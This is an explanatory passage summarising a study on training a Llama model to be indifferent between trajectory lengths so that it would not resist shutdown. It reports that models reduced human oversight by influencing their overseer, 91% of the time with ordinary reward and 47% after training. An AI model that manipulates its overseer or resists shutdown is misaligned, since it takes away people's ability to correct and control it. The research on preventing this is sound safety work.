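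Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a training method that depends on a lack of memory. They gave a small Llama model repeated choices between a short trajectory and a long one, and lowered the reward when it chose the same length again. On the second of two choices, for example, their formula multiplies the reward by about 0.89 for repeating the first length and 1.12 for switching. A model that remembered its earlier choices could alternate between the lengths, but the researchers hid those choices from it, so the best it could do was to choose at random.

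The trained model chose the longer trajectory in 436 of 1,000 new prompts, while a model trained with an ordinary reward chose it every time. In 100 other prompts, the models could reduce human oversight by influencing their overseer. The ordinary-reward model did so 91% of the time, and the trained model did so 47% of the time.

A rate of 47% is about what a coin toss would give, so the trained model may have treated influencing the overseer as another choice between lengths. Thornley expects capable agents to allow shutdown consistently, because they would see that resisting has a downside and only changes the probability of each length. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether agents trained this way behave as that theory predicts when outcomes are uncertain.

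Because random choices are easy to money-pump, the owner of such a model should not let its copies trade in shutdown times at all.
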